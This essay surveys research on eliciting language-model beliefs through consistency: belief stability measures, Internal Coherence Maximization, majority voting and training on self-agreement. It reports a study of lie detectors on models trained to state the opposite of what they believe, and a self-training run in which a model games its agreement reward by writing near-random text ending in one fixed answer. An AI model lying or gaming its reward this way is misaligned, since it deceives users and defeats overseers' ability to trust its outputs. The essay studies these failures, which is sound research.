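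This is a more modest use of consistency, and it avoids the problem of popular mistakes because it aims to find what the model believes, even if the belief is false. But reading beliefs from a model's internal activity remains difficult. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The researchers had checked that these hidden beliefs appeared in the models' written reasoning and carried over to new tasks. Detectors that used internal activity or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Another language model that read the written reasoning did better, with 82% accuracy when honest and dishonest answers were weighted equally. The comparison favours this last method, because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning.

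### Belief stability

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad proposed a measure of how well one of a model's beliefs fits with its others. In their example, a model rates "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" as equally likely. If it also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief that Oslo is in Norway is the more fragile of the two.

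Let P be a statement that the model believes, and let x be any other statement that it doesn't reject. The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all x)

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such statements and P stays above the threshold given 176 of them, its stability is 0.88.

A model doesn't output these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them with a probe from *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025). The probe can classify a statement as true, false or neither. To estimate Pr(P | x), they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied the probe to the model's internal activity.

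The researchers tested 12 models on three subjects. A typical model's beliefs had an average stability of 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the differences in stability. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, the less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, even when the beliefs had started out equally probable.

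Stability in this sense is close to what coherentists want from a justified belief, but it measures persistence rather than truth. If a model had absorbed a whole school of bad medicine, a false belief about a drug could be very stable, while a correct belief that conflicted with that school would be fragile. The measure also depends on information from outside the model, because the researchers trained the probe on statements with known labels.

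### Labels that predict one another

Anthropic researchers and their collaborators applied coherence to a whole set of answers at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, called their method Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts with a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels, such as true or false, with the highest score

U = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

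The sum measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can guess each label after seeing all the others. The weight α sets how much mutual predictability counts relative to contradictions.

A set of claims might contain 5 + 4 = 9, 5 + 4 = 8, 7 + 6 = 13 and 7 + 6 = 12. If we label the correct sums true and the others false, and the model can guess each label from the other three with a probability of 0.9, the natural logarithms of the four probabilities add up to −0.42. If we label all four claims true, the labels might be even easier to guess. With a probability of 0.95 for each label, the sum is −0.21. But 5 + 4 can't be both 9 and 8, and 7 + 6 can't be both 13 and 12. The formula counts each of these contradictions twice, once in each order, so when α is 1 it subtracts 4 from the sum. The correct labels then score −0.42 and the all-true labels score −4.21.

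We could also label the two wrong sums true and the two right ones false. This breaks no rule, since no two different answers to the same question are both labeled true. It would score lower only if the model gave those labels lower probabilities. If the probability were 0.7 for each, the score would be −1.43. A pretrained model probably would give them lower probabilities, because people seldom write "true" after a wrong sum. The contradiction rule doesn't rule out the reversed labels, so the method depends on what the model has already learned from text.

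Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It fixes any contradictions that a new label creates and keeps the label if the score improves. It occasionally keeps a label that lowers the score so that the search doesn't get stuck.

The researchers then trained models on the resulting labels. On school mathematics problems and on questions that invite common misconceptions, these models did as well as models trained on correct labels. On a third task, judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on human labels. A majority vote of four people determined the correct answers for that task, while each human training label came from one person, so the model had learned to predict the human consensus better than individual people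 could.

The method also did well on a task that people do badly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, human judges picked out the man's post 60% of the time. The method did so 80% of the time, matching the result with correct labels. In a larger experiment, the researchers used the method to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. A scoring model from Anthropic gave similar overall scores to this chatbot and one trained with human labels. The chatbot trained with the method scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

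Wen and colleagues also designed a task that the method had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better whenever it contained the word "sun". They asked the model only which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

Coherence can therefore bring out a concept that the model already has, but it can't supply a missing one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that several methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation to the process that generates the right answers. The paper also describes the procedure as only partly unsupervised, since pretraining came first. If the method finds truths about the world, the information must have come from the training text.

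### Simpler methods and harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods came close to the same results. On the mathematics problems and the chatbot responses, for example, training a model on its own first guesses, with the contradictions removed, worked almost as well. The team also had trouble reproducing the original method. Its labels for the chatbot responses rose to about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%, although Wen's team had confirmed the settings. Someone using the method without an answer key wouldn't have known to stop before the accuracy fell.

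They noticed another problem with the questions about misconceptions. The consistency rule for this dataset required two responses to get the same label exactly when the answer key gave them the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government. If all the responses are wrong and one is obviously wrong, labeling that one wrong means the rule requires the others to be labeled wrong too. Some of the method's success on this dataset may therefore have come from the answer key.

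Many of the same researchers then built harder tests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested consistency probes and a method related to Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. In one experiment, they paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than 2. The size of the drop seemed to depend on how much the irrelevant feature stood out to the model.

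Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, almost every method still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. Left-leaning and right-leaning statements form two coherent groups, and that division was apparently more prominent in the model than the one between true and false.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics solutions with claims about political values, which have no agreed answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the values. No method reached 60% on their measure, where 50% means equal confidence about both. The contradiction rules don't help because a model can give consistent answers even when a question has no correct answer.

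These tests didn't include the original method, which might have done better than the related method that takes less compute. But its score has no term for truth either, and political leaning could make labels very easy to predict from one another. On questions that nobody can check, such a failure would go unnoticed.

### When more votes make things worse

The most common way to use a model's self-consistency is to ask the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard justification. If the answers are independent and each has a more than 50% chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. If each answer has a 60% chance, for example, the majority has about a 65% chance of being right with three answers and about 98% with 101.

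Suppose instead that a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and scattered other answers 15% of the time. If we sample one answer, we get the common mistake 45% of the time. If we sample 100 and choose the most frequent, chance can still put the right answer ahead, but the mistake leads about 69% of the time. With 1,000 answers it leads about 96% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

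Taking more votes only shows more precisely which answer the model gives most often. The correct answer, with 40% of the votes, would have won if the wrong votes had been spread over enough different answers that none of them reached 40%.

### Agreement as a reward

Researchers can also train a model to give more consistent answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. Without checking whether the answers were correct, they gave each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 if it didn't. Training made rewarded solutions more likely.

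This worked well at first. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new competition problems as a model trained with correct answers. At its best, its accuracy was roughly double that of the original model. On the third and hardest set, which had 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving.

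The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. If all 32 solutions end in the same number, they all match the majority and earn the full reward. The model's answers were then almost perfectly coherent but almost unrelated to the mathematics, much as one would expect from the isolation objection.

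Longer training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse. Shafayat and colleagues point out that engineers can avoid it by stopping in time, but they recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which reintroduces an outside check.

The early gains are harder to explain than the collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if a model trains on a single question with this reward, the probability of its most common answer goes to 1, whether or not the answer is right. The model that preferred a mistake by 45% to 40% would eventually always make it. Training on agreement should then only make a model give its most common answers more often.

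Models train on many questions at once, and the same weights produce all the answers. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in batches of realistic size, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own reward, and almost all of it came from the other questions. Correct solutions pushed the weights in a shared direction, while mistakes on different questions pushed them in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

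To test this explanation, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the rewards in training based on correct answers. They then compared the new direction of training with the original, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged, with an estimate of 1.01. Reversing them by a rule that depended on the length of the solution lowered the figure to 0.29 when 20% were reversed and to −0.13 at about 31%. Mistakes that followed a pattern therefore changed the direction of training far more than equally frequent random mistakes.

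Training a model on agreement among its own answers can correct some of the problems where its most common answer is wrong. Among the 134 hardest problems in a test set that the model hadn't trained on, its most common answer was wrong for 66 before this training. After 20 steps, it was right for 13 of these, about three times as many as one would expect from drawing new samples.

Training on agreement improved accuracy more than a simple vote could, because it spread successful methods from some problems to others. Training on correct answers helped more. On the full test set of 500 problems, the majority answer among 64 was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on agreement and 84.5% after training on correct answers. These were short runs with one small model.

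The explanation also implies that agreement should fail when mistakes recur across many questions, as with widely held misconceptions, because such mistakes don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues expect verification to matter most in these cases. For example, a model that has absorbed a false theory of medicine would make related errors about many patients, and training on agreement would reinforce the theory.

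### A check that doesn't depend on agreement

Mathematicians can check some of a model's answers without relying on the model's own judgment. If a model writes its proof in code, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If most of the model's attempts at a long calculation share a sign error, a majority vote can't catch it, but a formal proof that relied on the wrong sign would normally fail. The checker only examines the code, so someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the mathematicians intended.
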